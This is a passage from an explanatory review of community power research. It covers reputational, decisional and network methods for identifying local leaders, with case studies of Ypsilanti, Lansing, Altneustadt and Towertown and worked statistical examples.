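| Burlington, a small Indiana city and "Cornucopia", Illinois | Concealed and symbolic leaders had sharply different positions in local society |
| A Kentucky county (Sutton) | Concealed and symbolic leaders had similar positions; leaders were more visible and had stronger ties to public office |
| One urban and two rural communities (Mulford) | Concealed leaders only in the urban community |
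| Two small Texas towns (Preston and colleagues) | Few concealed or symbolic leaders in either |

Preston, Spiekerman and Guseman (1972), in *The Identification of Leadership in Two Texas Communities*, chose towns with very different populations and economies. Because they found leaders highly visible in both, they suggested that Bonjean's technique is more valuable in larger places. Mulford (1965), in *Comment on the Identification of Leaders*, offers similar evidence, but he had only one urban community and could not separate the effect of its size from that of its other characteristics. Sutton found three concealed leaders in a rural county, which doesn't fit the pattern.

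Sutton still found the types useful because they distinguished members of the factions that mattered in the county's decisions. A "concealed" leader may therefore be someone whom middle-level leaders overlook because he belongs to another faction, not because he works in secret. Mulford suggested instead that concealed leaders might do the practical work while symbolic leaders express what the community values. Researchers could test this by checking whether concealed leaders appear in decision records more often than symbolic leaders.

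### Do the lists differ only because of how researchers drew them up?

Two methods could rank everyone in a city in the same order and still produce different lists. If one researcher keeps the top 10 names and another keeps the top 50, only 10 of the 50 names, or 20 percent, appear on both lists. Hoffmann-Lange concludes that the choice of method and threshold determines the size and structure of the elite that a study finds. In a Danish study that she describes, Anton Larsen and Christoph Ellersgaard started with 5,079 members of 1,256 committees and ended with a core elite of 423, which would have been different if they had used another threshold for the number of ties.

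In New Haven, Dahl identified 50 top leaders and another 1,063 sub-leaders who had taken part in at least one decision, so his results can yield a short list or a long one. If a reputational list of 50 names included 10 of the top leaders and 30 of the sub-leaders, a critic could report that 20 percent of the reputed leaders had real influence, while a defender could report that 80 percent had taken part in decisions.

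What a study counts can matter as much as where it sets the cut-off, as the example of organizations in the Syracuse section showed. Hoffmann-Lange summarizes a study of American energy and health policy in which Edward Laumann and David Knoke found that the main actors were organizations, not individuals. A list of people would have divided each organization's influence among whichever employees happened to testify or attend.

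Bonjean hoped that asking leaders to rank one another would make an arbitrary cut-off unnecessary, but Sutton still had to decide that two nominations made someone a leader. Publishing everyone's scores is more useful because readers can then try several cut-offs. If agreement stays low at every cut-off, list length cannot explain it.

### How much disagreement can random error produce?

Measures also disagree because each can be inconsistent. An informant may forget a name, or a researcher may pick a slightly unusual set of decisions. Reliability is a measure's consistency, so a reliability of 0.6 means that two equivalent versions of the measure, such as surveys of two different but similar groups of informants, would correlate at 0.6. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

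Unreliable measures correlate less strongly than the things they measure. The standard formula for this loss, which statisticians call attenuation, is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose a reputational measure has a reliability of 0.6 and a decisional measure has a reliability of 0.7. Even if both measured exactly the same thing, their scores would correlate at only about 0.65, the square root of 0.6 × 0.7. An observed correlation of 0.30 would therefore imply a true correlation of 0.30 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.46.

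The loss looks even larger when researchers compare short lists instead of scores. In the example of overlap at the start, two methods each list the top 40 of 400 candidates, and the lists share 16 names, or 40 percent. Two imperfect measures of the same thing would produce about that much overlap. If their scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.65, the lists will share about 17 names on average. With a correlation of 0.30, they would share about 9.

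Correlations between measures of power are hard to interpret unless we know how reliable each measure is. Hoffmann-Lange cites Franz Urban Pappi's finding from a West German city that people's reputation for power correlated at 0.43 with how central they were in the city's communication network. Pappi concluded that the two measures reflect different aspects of influence. If their reliabilities were 0.6 and 0.7, the true correlation would be about 0.66. If both were 0.9, it would be about 0.48, and Pappi's conclusion would be much better supported.

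The correction for attenuation assumes that the errors in the two measures are random and unrelated. If the same newspaper influences both the informants and the researcher's choice of decisions, both measures may overstate the power of people the newspaper covers favourably. The observed correlation is then too high, and the correction raises it further.

### Separating the method from the kind of power

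When a study uses only one method for each kind of power, such as interviews for reputation and documents for participation, researchers cannot tell whether low agreement reflects a difference between the kinds of power or between the methods. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to separate these possibilities. A researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compares all the correlations.

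In this invented example, a researcher measures the same people's influence over schools and over redevelopment in two ways. Informants rate each person's influence on each issue, and documents show how often that person prevailed in decisions on it. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities.

| | Reputation: schools | Reputation: redevelopment | Decisions: schools | Decisions: redevelopment |
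|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reputation: schools** | (0.60) | | | |
| **Reputation: redevelopment** | 0.50 | (0.60) | | |
| **Decisions: schools** | 0.30 | 0.15 | (0.70) | |
| **Decisions: redevelopment** | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.70) |

Across methods, both figures for the same kind of influence are 0.30, higher than the 0.15 and 0.12 for different kinds. Informants can therefore to some extent tell school leaders from redevelopment leaders.

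They are lower, however, than the 0.50 between the two reputations. Corrected for unreliability, the 0.50 rises to about 0.83, while the 0.20 between the two sets of decisions rises only to about 0.29. Informants see nearly the same leaders in both fields, but the documents show mostly different ones. The simplest explanation is that a general reputation spills over from one field to the other, much as Wolfinger feared. Alternatively, the same people may lead in both fields behind the scenes, and the documents miss them. A third method, such as direct observation of meetings and private negotiations, could help decide between these explanations.

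Given and Mitchell had the beginnings of such a matrix in Ohio, because they looked at business, civic organizations, schools and local government separately. But they had only six reputed influentials to analyse in each town, far too few for useful correlations.

### What evidence would settle the matter?

A retest soon after the first survey, with a new set of similar informants, would show how much disagreement random error could explain. William D'Antonio and Eugene Erickson, whom Rice cites, defended the reputational technique as highly reliable. If they were right, inconsistency explains little of its low agreement with other methods. But high reliability doesn't answer Wolfinger's criticism, since informants can make the same mistake in both surveys. Conway's comparison with earlier surveys was not a retest of this kind, because power could have changed between them.

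Measuring each kind of power in several ways would show whether the kinds are distinct. If they are, two reputational surveys should agree with each other better than either agrees with a record of participation, and the same should hold for two records of participation compared with a survey. Sutton had part of this evidence, because two levels of leaders rated the same people.

The most direct test of Gamson's claim would be to record people's reputations and preferences first, then see who got their way. A survey taken after the decisions could make reputation look like the cause of success, because winning a public fight gives people a reputation. Miller's Seattle study came close to such a test, but on only one issue. Schumaker's Lawrence data are a better basis for one because they include preferences and outcomes on 29 issues, as well as a ranking of notables by reputation. A researcher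 would have to select the decisions made after the ranking and compare reputed leaders with less prominent people who wanted the same outcomes.

None of these studies combined retests, several measures of each kind and prediction of later outcomes, so it is too early to say that low agreement generally shows several kinds of power. Random error and differences in list length can explain much of the low agreement, and researchers should rule them out first because they are the easiest to check.

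### Could all the methods agree and still be wrong?

Bachrach and Baratz raised a problem that better agreement between methods would not solve. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962) they argued that some people exercise power by confining decisions to safe issues. They used the term "mobilization of bias" for the values, myths and procedures that favour some groups in this way. Suppose tenants want rent control but never propose it, because they know the council will refuse to discuss it. A researcher then has no decision on rent control to reconstruct. Informants may name the people who win open disputes, and those people may also hold the top offices. All three methods would then agree, and all three would miss the landlords' power over the tenants. Stone (2006) notes that Bachrach and Baratz were offering an alternative to both schools, not defending Hunter.

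Bachrach and Baratz applied the argument to New Haven, where the Citizens Action Commission, an advisory body with many business leaders, had not opposed Mayor Richard Lee's redevelopment proposals. Dahl counted this as evidence that business did not dominate the programme. Bachrach and Baratz thought the commission might have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would dislike.

Wolfinger replied that the commission's silence was only one piece of Dahl's evidence, and that many people in New Haven came to see the commission as controlled by the mayor. He also reported that, by one measure of programme size in 1966, New Haven's urban renewal came to $790.25 per resident, against an average of $53.51 for all cities. Other cities had business leaders too, so their approval cannot by itself explain why New Haven's programme was so large, though New Haven's business leaders could still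 have limited what it included.

Wolfinger argued more broadly that nobody could do sound research on nondecisions. He thought the necessary data were difficult or impossible to obtain, and that even the obtainable data would not support sensible conclusions about who had power. Bachrach and Baratz had since studied Baltimore, but Wolfinger thought their account differed little from an ordinary story of political controversy. By 1970 they defined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. As Wolfinger observed, this definition seems to make every victory a nondecision. Their Baltimore examples included both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces. If opposite events can both be evidence of suppression, the concept is too loose to test.

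His criticism of that definition is convincing, but it doesn't show that suppression never happens. Wolfinger himself mentions Andrew McFarland's suggestion that comparing communities might reveal nonevents. If tenants in ten similar cities have demanded rent control and those in an eleventh have not, a researcher can investigate why. The tenants in the eleventh city might fear their landlords, or their rents might be low.

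Another approach is to look at who benefits. Domhoff treats the distribution of things everyone wants, such as income and long life, as a separate sign of power. A researcher can measure infant mortality in a neighbourhood whether or not anyone has raised it at a council meeting. Domhoff acknowledges the weakness that some benefits are unintended. Unequal outcomes can also suggest that an issue was suppressed without showing who suppressed it.

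### Should researchers start from positions?

Scott accepts that the methods complement one another but doesn't give them equal weight. He thinks research should begin with the structure of top positions in a society's main organizations. Knowing this structure helps researchers choose important decisions to study and gives them independent knowledge of what people are trying to perceive when they judge who has power. Researchers can also map the connections between positions, such as when the same person sits on several company boards.

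Research by John Higley and colleagues provides some support for this order of work. According to Hoffmann-Lange, they asked people in elite positions in the United States, Australia and West Germany which influential people they dealt with on the national issue where they had been most active. Most of the people named also held elite positions, and a small number held no leadership position at all. Positions were therefore a good starting point, and the interviews added names that would have been missing from a directory. But because officeholders did the naming, people outside their circles were less likely to be named.

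In Newtown, a list of the top posts at the largest employers would have included the managers of the absentee-owned corporation, whom the reputational list missed. But the list of posts would not have shown whether those managers took any interest in running the town.

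## Ypsilanti: corporate managers withdraw from civic leadership

In Newtown, the managers of the absentee-owned corporation were missing from the list of reputed leaders. Robert Schulze had already found a similar absence in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and had traced the city's leading businessmen back to 1823 to see when it began. His 1956 dissertation gave the city the pseudonym Cibola. *Economic Dominance and Community Power in a Middle-Sized City* (Clelland 1960) repeated much of the study in Lansing, the state capital, and compared the two cities.

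Ypsilanti had 18,302 residents in 1950 and was about 30 miles from a much larger city. Until about 1930, most of its leading businesses had local owners. During the Second World War an enormous absentee-owned defence plant opened two miles outside the city limits, and the population more than doubled in under three years.

### Economic dominants and public leaders

Schulze began by listing people by position. He identified the largest manufacturers, banks and savings and loan companies by their number of employees, capital and assessed property value, and called the people in their top posts "economic dominants."

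For his other, reputational list, Schulze asked the heads of voluntary associations to name the city's outstanding leaders, and he called the people they chose the public leaders. Association heads might favour people who join associations, so he also asked the economic dominants and the public leaders themselves. All three groups gave much the same names, so even the dominants mostly did not name one another.

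Only 2 of the 17 economic dominants at the time of the study (about 12 percent) were also public leaders. Clelland's percentages for the public leaders all fit a list of 18 people, so these 2 were about 11 percent of that list.

Schulze then reconstructed several recent community decisions, mostly from interviews with people on both lists. The public leaders, who were largely middle-class businessmen and professionals, had been the most influential. The dominants, especially the managers of absentee-owned firms, had kept out of local issues. Schulze thought the dominants still had power but used it only when they wanted to veto something, and that without their backing the public leaders struggled to solve the city's problems.

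### Office-holding over more than a century

Schulze had no survey of reputations from 1850, so he used public office-holding as a rough sign of how far earlier dominants had taken part in civic life. Clelland did the same for Lansing.

| Period | Ypsilanti: economic dominants | Held public office | Lansing: economic dominants | Held public office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1823–1860 | 12 | 10 (83%) | Not studied | Not studied |
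| 1860–1900 | 21 | 17 (81%) | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| 1900–1940 | 43 | 12 (28%) | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| From 1940 | 31 | 7 (23%) | 73 | 10 (14%) |

The Lansing figures start in 1859 and end in 1959, while those for Ypsilanti end in 1954.

Schulze linked the withdrawal to three changes in Ypsilanti's economy. Local manufacturers became suppliers to a few large plants elsewhere, outside corporations set up or bought plants in the city, and local businesses shared fewer directors. Before 1900, 70 percent of the dominants had business ties with one another, but by the end of the study only about 25 percent did. A man with money in several local firms had reason to care about the whole city, while the manager of a branch plant answered to a head office elsewhere.

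### Did absentee ownership start the withdrawal?

Clelland noticed that absentee ownership came too late to explain the decline in office-holding in Ypsilanti, because local owners had stopped holding office long before outsiders bought their firms. The share of dominants who held office fell from 81 percent in the second period to 28 percent in the third (1900–1940), when only 2 of the 43 dominants were officers of absentee-owned corporations. Excluding those two could not raise the rate above 12 in 41, or 29 percent.

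Clelland also divided Lansing's figures into 20-year periods, which show more closely when the break came. The share of dominants in public office was 85 percent in 1859–1880, 55 percent in 1880–1900 and 18 percent in 1900–1920. Dominants served as mayor in 25 of the 41 years up to 1899, and none did in the next 60 years. Clelland checked whether the fall came from his lists growing to include less important people, but it was almost as steep when he kept only about 20 top dominants in each period. The city had also created more offices for them to fill.

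He suggested that national markets and stricter state and federal controls had turned businessmen's attention away from city hall. Businessmen may also have lost some of these offices to political rivals. Domhoff writes in *Power at the Local Level* that workers who moved to American cities between 1870 and 1920 challenged the local elites through Democratic Party machines and the Socialist Party. A count of officeholders does not show whether a banker stopped running for mayor or ran and lost.

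The Ypsilanti figures suggest that absentee ownership may have mattered more after 1940 than Clelland thought. He believed the new owners had perhaps just continued the habits of the local owners before them. Officers of absentee-owned corporations made up 17 of the 31 dominants in the last period. Among the dominants at the time of the study, none of those from absentee-owned firms had ever held public office, compared with 60 percent of the local ones. If none of the 17 had held office, all seven officeholders came from the other 14 dominants, a rate of 50 percent. Local owners would then have been more active than in 1900–1940, and the absentee managers would explain why the total stayed low. Fourteen people are too few for much confidence in that rate, but it is consistent with absentee ownership prolonging a withdrawal that had begun for other reasons.

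### Lansing: as many absentee owners, less withdrawal

Absentee-owned firms also dominated the economy of Lansing, a city of about 100,000 residents. Nine of its ten largest industrial and commercial businesses by assessed value were absentee-owned. If absentee ownership were enough to produce the Ypsilanti pattern, Clelland should have found it in Lansing.

He found a much weaker version. To compile the reputational list, he asked two well-informed people in each of seven fields, including business, unions and religion, to name the city's most influential residents. Of the 39 public leaders on the resulting list, 13 were also on his list of 39 economic dominants. The public leaders rated 15 people most influential, and 8 of them, including the top four, were dominants. Managers of absentee-owned firms were less common among the public leaders than local dominants were, but they had held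 public office at about the same rate, 27 percent compared with 25 percent.

The public leaders also described how 11 local issues had been settled, including a hospital fund drive and a ban on Sunday shopping. Dominants were a third of the public leaders but received slightly more than half of the mentions of influential public leaders. Dominants who were not on the public leader list were rarely mentioned. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the public leaders chose the issues and described how they were settled, and Clelland did not interview the dominants missing from the list.

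Counting only top executives also exaggerates the withdrawal. An average of 9.7 dominants sat on the board of Lansing's Chamber of Commerce each year in the 1930s, but only 3.1 did in the 1950s. However, the largest firms increasingly sent lower-ranking executives. When Clelland included them, the average fell only from 10.4 to 6.5. One large absentee-owned company, which he called U.S. Motors, had its general manager, publicity director and personnel director among the public leaders.

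Clelland attributed the contrast between the cities mainly to Lansing's independence and steadier growth. Lansing's main factories were in or close to the city, and few of its dominants lived beyond the suburbs. In Ypsilanti, executives who wanted better housing had to live elsewhere. Business ties had also survived better in Lansing, where 64 percent of the dominants still had them after 1940. But the cities also differed in size, the presence of the state government, and many other ways, so comparing only these two cannot show which difference mattered. Clelland and William Form published a comparison of the two cities in 1964, calling Lansing "Wheelsburg".

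### A southern city where managers stayed involved

Clelland reviewed earlier research and found other cases like Ypsilanti. In the New England city known as "Yankee City", in an industrial city called "Steelport" and in 30 small cities in New York State, executives of outside firms had either withdrawn from local power or met effective opposition. These outcomes differ because a manager who tries to lead and fails has not withdrawn.

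By contrast, Rolland Pellegrin and Charles Coates reported in 1956 that executives of absentee-owned firms in a large southern city they called Bigtown still shaped civic projects by granting or withholding support. In Clelland's summary, these executives made up most of the city's power elite and generally worked for the benefit of the community while looking after their companies' interests. They had not particularly sought the role, but a "power vacuum" had drawn them in.

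Bigtown and Ypsilanti have more in common than the two conclusions suggest. In both, corporate managers could stop a project by refusing to support it, though they did so regularly in Bigtown and seldom in Ypsilanti.

Managers' involvement increased with the size of the city, from Ypsilanti to Lansing to Bigtown. Three cities would fall into that order by chance one time in six, and Pellegrin and Coates, who studied Bigtown, used different procedures from the two Michigan studies.

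### Do managers stay away because their careers lie elsewhere?

A branch manager who expects a promotion to another city has little reason to spend years on a hospital board. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, Schulze found that managers' "community roots were the most shallow" of the people he studied. The same article reports that an official at one company's head office told the company's manager in Worcester, Massachusetts, "We couldn't care less what happens in Worcester."

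Later research on the loss of corporate headquarters supports this explanation. Heying (1997), in *Civic Elites and Corporate Delocalization*, presented evidence from Atlanta and other cities that elites had become less engaged in civic life. He argued that when a company's ownership is no longer tied to a place, its executives gain less from organizing the community around local development. He expected mergers among banks and utilities to worsen the decline. The heads of these businesses had been prominent in many cities, since a bank or power company with only local customers could grow only if its city did.

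A Brookings paper (2006) found a similar decline in surveys of corporate leaders in Baltimore, where ambitious executives saw the city as a step toward jobs elsewhere. But financial firms remained heavily represented on the Greater Baltimore Committee, the city's main organization of business leaders, so a membership list would not have shown much of the change. In *Corporate Citizenship and Urban Problem Solving*, Connolly, Wolman and colleagues (2006) described what cities had lost. Organizations of chief executives had been able to commit their companies' money quickly, along with their own time and skill at making deals, while a branch manager who needs permission from head office can do much less.

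This evidence shows that many executives became less active in civic life, but not that their companies had less influence. A company can have a publicity director stand in for an absent chief executive, as U.S. Motors could in Lansing.

### Or because firms avoid controversy?

According to Clelland, absentee-owned corporations advocated neutrality in local affairs. A company that sells cars all over the country gains little by taking sides over the location of a new city hall, and may make enemies. If that was why they stayed neutral, we would expect managers to have avoided elections but remained willing to serve on uncontroversial bodies.

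Lansing fits this prediction. None of its current dominants from absentee-owned firms had ever held elective office, though some had served on appointed boards. Since 1946, Oldsmobile, the city's leading business, had kept at least one second-level executive on the board of the Community Chest, a charity fundraising organization. But none of the current dominants from local firms had held elective office either, so avoiding controversy may have been common among large businesses, whoever owned them.

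### Or because they have no need to take part?

The remaining explanation is that a city may depend so heavily on a company's investment that officials protect its interests without being asked. Domhoff argues that the core of a local power structure is people who profit from rising land values, such as landlords, developers, bankers and newspaper publishers. Manufacturers sell most of their goods elsewhere and can treat a city as a replaceable production site. In his view, manufacturers have local power because they can leave, so landowners and the officials allied with them are eager to keep the manufacturers satisfied.

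Suppose one plant pays 20 percent of a city's property tax, and the council is considering a 5 percent increase in the tax rate. If the plant stays, revenue rises by 5 percent. If it closes, the city collects the higher rate on only 80 percent of the old tax base, so revenue falls by 16 percent. The increase loses money on average if the chance of closure is more than about 24 percent (5 ÷ 21), even without counting the lost jobs. A council that believes the risk is higher will probably never propose the increase. The plant's manager attends no meetings, makes no threats and, because the council never votes on the increase, appears in no record of a decision.

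A company's influence over the council depends on how likely officials think it is to move. Domhoff says most studies of plant location find that local taxes have only a minor effect on where companies build, so officials may often give up revenue to prevent a move that the company was not seriously considering.

A manager's absence from decisions is poor evidence that the company is weak, because a firm that nobody dares to offend may score zero on participation, just as an unimportant firm may. Absence isn't evidence of strength either. If it were counted that way, the claim that the company is powerful would be as untestable as the nondecisions that Wolfinger criticized.

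A company's threat to leave can make a city's dependence on it easier to see. The article in The New York Review of Books describes how the paper company Union Camp threatened to leave Savannah, Georgia, if local restrictions became too severe. The company paid $1.4 million a year in property tax on its plant, but local experts thought a fair assessment would have raised that to at least $5.1 million. The state legislature had helped protect the company by allowing industrial zones that Savannah could never annex. A study of city decisions alone would not have included that law.

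In a more recent case, Amazon stopped work on an office tower in Seattle while opposing a business tax that would support low-income housing, and the city dropped the tax, according to Architect's *The New Company Town*. Because the council had already acted, a decisional study would have detected the company's influence.

Some companies that can leave a town still involve themselves in its government. The Roosevelt Institute's *New Corporate Enclaves* describes firms that use their control over mobile investment to obtain tax relief and deregulation, and others that acquire governmental power of their own. It gives Starbase, the Texas town around SpaceX's launch site, as an example of both. A positional study would identify corporate power more easily in Starbase than in Ypsilanti.

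To test the explanation across cities, researchers need to separate a company's size from its ability to move. Pelton (1995), who studied a conflict over pollution from a tannery in Middlesboro, Kentucky, listed economic dominance, capital mobility and secrecy as separate bases of corporate power. A coal mine may employ half a town but cannot relocate, while an assembly plant of the same size may be able to. If officials are restrained by fear that a company will leave, towns with mines should be more willing to tax their main employer than otherwise similar towns with assembly plants, regardless of how often either employer's managers attend meetings.

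## Altneustadt and Towertown: influence as a network

Schulze and Clelland treated business ties among a city's economic dominants as one sign of how attached they were to the place. The American sociologist Edward Laumann and his German colleague Franz Urban Pappi used ties as their main evidence in a study of a small West German town they called Altneustadt, published as an article in 1973. In *Networks of Collective Action*, Laumann and Pappi (1976) turned the approach into a general framework for analysing social systems. In network analysis, a person's power depends partly on whom they are connected to and who connects them to everyone else.

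### Choosing the elite and recording its ties

The archive record of the survey, Pappi's *Gemeindestudie Jülich (Elite)* (1971), gives Altneustadt's real name as Jülich. The researchers identified the local elite by both position and reputation, and interviewers questioned them, apparently 46 people, in the spring of 1971. They asked about each person's offices, memberships, contacts with influential people and own influence on local politics. Respondents also gave their own positions, and those they thought other people and groups held, on four issues: municipal investment, interdenominational schooling, the reorganization of municipal boundaries and attracting industry.

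Laumann and Pappi studied three kinds of tie: business or professional dealings, social contact, and discussion of community affairs. Combining these with the information on offices, reputations and issues let them compare several measures of power for the same people. The data on issues are weaker than Dahl's reconstructed decisions, because people can hold a view without acting on it. But a researcher who adds how each issue ended can use the data to compare preferences with outcomes, as Schumaker later did in Lawrence.

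Pappi (1981), in *Die Netzwerkanalyse als Methode zur Untersuchung der Struktur kommunaler Eliten*, explained why researchers should measure the structure of an elite separately from its decisions. If they define the elite as the people who take part in decisions, then "the elite decides" is true by definition. Measuring the structure first lets them test whether it affects the outcome. Pappi suggested asking officeholders which members of their own group were generally influential. He took those named to be the people whom others had to take into account, whatever the issue.

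### Two ways of being central

Centrality is a person's importance in a network, judged from the pattern of ties. The simplest measure, degree, is the number of ties a person has. Betweenness counts the pairs of other people whose shortest connection runs through that person.

Suppose a town's elite has five members. Anna and Bernd are business partners and friends, and they discuss community affairs. Bernd also discusses community affairs with Clara, and Clara with Dieter. Dieter and Erika are friends who discuss community affairs too. There are no other ties, so a message from Anna can reach Erika only through Bernd, Clara and Dieter. The table counts each kind of tie separately and gives distance as the number of steps between two people.

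| Person | Ties of all kinds | Average distance to the other four | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Bernd | 4 | 1.75 | 3 |
| Clara | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Dieter | 3 | 1.75 | 3 |
| Erika | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |

Bernd has the most ties, and no one has fewer than Clara. But Clara has the highest betweenness, because Anna and Bernd can reach Dieter and Erika only through her. Bernd should have more influence if it comes from having close allies, while Clara should have more if it comes from passing on information or arranging deals between groups. These measures can't show which is true of a particular town.

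Researchers can also use distances to draw a map. In a technique called multidimensional scaling, they calculate the distance between every pair of people, and a computer program plots each person as a point so that people who are few steps apart lie close together. In the example, the points form a straight line with Clara in the middle. Someone reading the map would pick her as central, while someone reading a list of contacts would probably pick Bernd.

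In *Social Structure from Multiple Networks. I. Blockmodels of Roles and Positions*, White, Boorman and Breiger (1976) doubted that any such map suits a social network. They thought the essential feature of a network might be its "holes", the places where ties are absent, which a map tends to smooth over. For example, two rival party leaders who never speak to each other may both talk to the mayor and the newspaper editor. The map would show the rivals as neighbours because they are only two steps apart.

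White and colleagues proposed blockmodels instead. A blockmodel sorts people into sets whose members have similar ties to everyone else, and shows which sets have ties with which. The two party leaders would probably fall into the same set, but the model would show that members of that set don't talk to one another. A blockmodel also keeps each kind of tie separate, whereas a map needs either a separate space for each kind or a way of merging them. That seems to be an advantage for finding factions. A map is easier to read when a researcher mainly wants to know who is near the centre.

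### Does a central place predict reputation or victory?

Pappi found a correlation of 0.43 between centrality and reputation in a West German city. Squaring it gives 0.18, so differences in centrality account for about 18 percent of the variation in reputation. The relationship is clear, but many well-connected people could still have modest reputations, and many poorly connected people could have strong ones.

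Choosing people partly by reputation, as the researchers did in Altneustadt, can make such a correlation lower than it would be in the whole town. Everyone on the list already has some standing, and differences among well-regarded people are harder to predict than the difference between a bank president and an unknown resident. In *Positions in Multiple Network Systems, Part Two*, Burt (1977) examined how the possession of resources, another possible source of standing, was associated with prestige among the Altneustadt elite.

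A simple count of nominations can also mislead, because some groups name more people than others. Pappi proposed a model for separating these effects. It groups people into sectors such as business, the churches and the parties on the city council, and then looks at each pair of sectors:

log(m ÷ n) = θ + α + β + γ

Here m is the number of times members of one sector named members of another, and n is the number of times they could have done so but didn't. The overall level of naming is θ, the first sector's readiness to name anyone is α, and the second sector's general tendency to be named is β. The first sector's special tendency to name the second is γ. Suppose θ is −2.2, which corresponds to naming 10 percent of the possible people, and α is zero. If β for business is 0.8, an average sector will name about 20 percent of business leaders. If γ between one party and business is 0.5, that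 party will name about 29 percent of them. The extra 9 points are evidence about the party's relationship with business, not about how powerful business is in general.

Predicting who wins is harder to test than predicting reputation, because there are so few issues. If each of the four issues in the Altneustadt survey had two possible outcomes, coin tosses would predict all four correctly one time in 16. The issues also may not be independent. If one coalition controls the council, it may win on all four for the same reason, in which case four correct predictions provide little more evidence than one.

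Pappi suggested a more informative test, based on how people trade influence. Suppose a headmaster cares only about a new school, a factory owner cares only about an industrial site, and they belong to rival coalitions. In a perfect market for influence, they would trade support. Pappi wanted to test the opposing idea that people trade mainly within their own coalition, which would rule out this deal. The structure of ties would then affect the result even if everyone's wishes and resources stayed the same. Researchers would learn most from issues on which the two ideas predict different winners.

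### A matching town in Illinois

Laumann extended the approach to the United States in a 1977 article with Peter Marsden and Joseph Galaskiewicz on a city they called Towertown. Andrews and Herzberg (1985) describe it as a midwestern community of 32,000 people, 60 miles from a large metropolitan centre, with 109 formal organizations and a state university of almost 24,000 students. Laumann and his colleagues had looked for a city to match Altneustadt, where the largest employer was a scientific research centre.

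Galaskiewicz's book *Exchange Networks and Community Politics* (1979) studied ties between Towertown's organizations. This change in the unit of analysis can alter the results considerably, as the Syracuse example showed. Organizations can exchange information, exchange resources such as money, or share a leader, such as a council member who also chairs a hospital board.

Christian Melbeck compared organizations in the two towns in one of a group of essays by Holtmann, Gabriel and colleagues (1990) in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*. For Altneustadt he used a later survey by Pappi instead of the 1971 one. He first compared reputations. In Altneustadt, 72 people made 1,444 nominations of influential organizations, about 20 each. In Towertown, 95 people made 2,937, about 31 each. Melbeck took the difference as a sign that power was less centralized in the American town. That is plausible,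 but people also give more names when an interviewer encourages them to, so the averages are weak evidence by themselves.

His comparison of sectors is more informative because it accounts for the number of organizations in each. In the table below, 1.0 means that organizations in a sector received the average number of nominations for their town, and 2.0 means twice the average.

| Sector | Altneustadt | Towertown |
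|---|---|---|
| City council, excluding party groups | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Other levels of government | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Media | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Religious organizations | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Trade unions | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Other levels of government had about twice the relative standing in Towertown that they had in Altneustadt. Two of them were among Towertown's ten most frequently named organizations. Melbeck attributed this to the way Americans divide local government. A separate school or water district can raise its own taxes and need not follow the city's boundaries. In the early 1980s the United States had 82,290 local units of government, more than nine times West Germany's 8,744, though it had only about four times as many people.

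A sector's average can hide large differences within it. Three parishes in the centre of Altneustadt had above-average reputations for power, but parishes in outlying districts pulled the religious average down. In Towertown, the hospital board received far more nominations than most organizations while it was planning a new hospital that many people opposed. Polsby had suspected that informants name whoever is involved in the current controversy, which may explain the board's score.

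### More talk in one town, more shared leaders in the other

Melbeck then measured the density of the networks, which is the number of reported ties divided by the number possible. Leaders of organizations, whom he called agents, reported the ties. In Altneustadt 51 agents could each report ties to 113 other organizations, so the maximum was 51 × 113 = 5,763. They reported 651 exchanges of information, which gives a density of 0.11.

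| | Altneustadt | Towertown |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 114 | 101 |
| Agents interviewed | 51 | 77 |
| Information ties | 651 | 1,449 |
| Density of information ties | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Ties through shared leaders | 710 | 112 |
| Density of ties through shared leaders | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Towertown's organizations exchanged more information than Altneustadt's but shared hardly any leaders. In Towertown the powerful organizations were especially well connected in the information network, whereas in Altneustadt the best-connected organizations were those that helped prepare decisions or keep a check on them, not those that made them. Altneustadt's city council and the Christian Democrats (CDU), who held a majority on it, had surprisingly few information ties, but they shared many leaders with each other and with other important organizations. The opposition Social Democrats shared leaders with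 only a few organizations, none of them linked to the centre of power.

A researcher who had recorded only information ties would therefore have found the powerful organizations in Towertown but missed them in Altneustadt. The comparison's most useful result for study design is that the same kind of tie can indicate power well in one town and poorly in another.

Melbeck argues that Towertown's organizations had to keep talking because no single body could settle much alone, so they needed allies. A party with a majority on a German council could decide without outside support and needed information mainly to learn which problems required action. The argument fits both networks, but there are only two towns, which also differed in other ways. Altneustadt's list included 21 cultural, social and sports clubs, compared with 6 in Towertown. If council members in small German towns commonly chair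 the football club or the choir, part of the difference in shared leaders may reflect club life more than government.

Melbeck also connected shared leaders with Bachrach and Baratz's second face of power. He thought that a stable group of people who run the party, the council and the main associations is well placed to keep disputes from becoming public. Such a group does have the opportunity, but to show that it acted on it, a researcher would need a case in which somebody tried to raise an issue and the group stopped it.

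### Who belongs in the network?

Every measure in a network study depends on whom the researcher includes. Suppose Clara holds no important office and few informants name her. A researcher who selects the elite by position and reputation will leave her out, and the network will split into two unconnected pairs. This method can easily miss people who link groups without leading them, and betweenness is most useful for identifying such people.

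Pappi proposed a rule for organizations based outside a town. The researcher should leave them out if they make decisions for all towns of a certain kind, but they may belong in the network if they make a decision about this town in particular. Under this rule, a study of Ypsilanti would not include the finance ministry because of a national tax law, but it might include a corporation's head office because of a decision to expand or close the local plant. The rule is sensible, though it requires the researcher to know something about the decisions before drawing up the list of organizations. Melbeck (1998), in *Comparing Local Policy Networks*, returned to the two towns and treated the boundary as a problem that community studies share with research on policy networks.

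Missing ties are another problem. Suppose Bernd and Dieter meet regularly to discuss community affairs, but both forget to mention it. When the researcher adds that tie, Clara's betweenness falls from 4 to 0, because nobody needs her to reach the other side any more. Bernd's degree rises only from 4 to 5. Betweenness can therefore be far more sensitive than degree to a single forgotten contact, and researchers who report betweenness should check how it changes when a few ties are added or removed.

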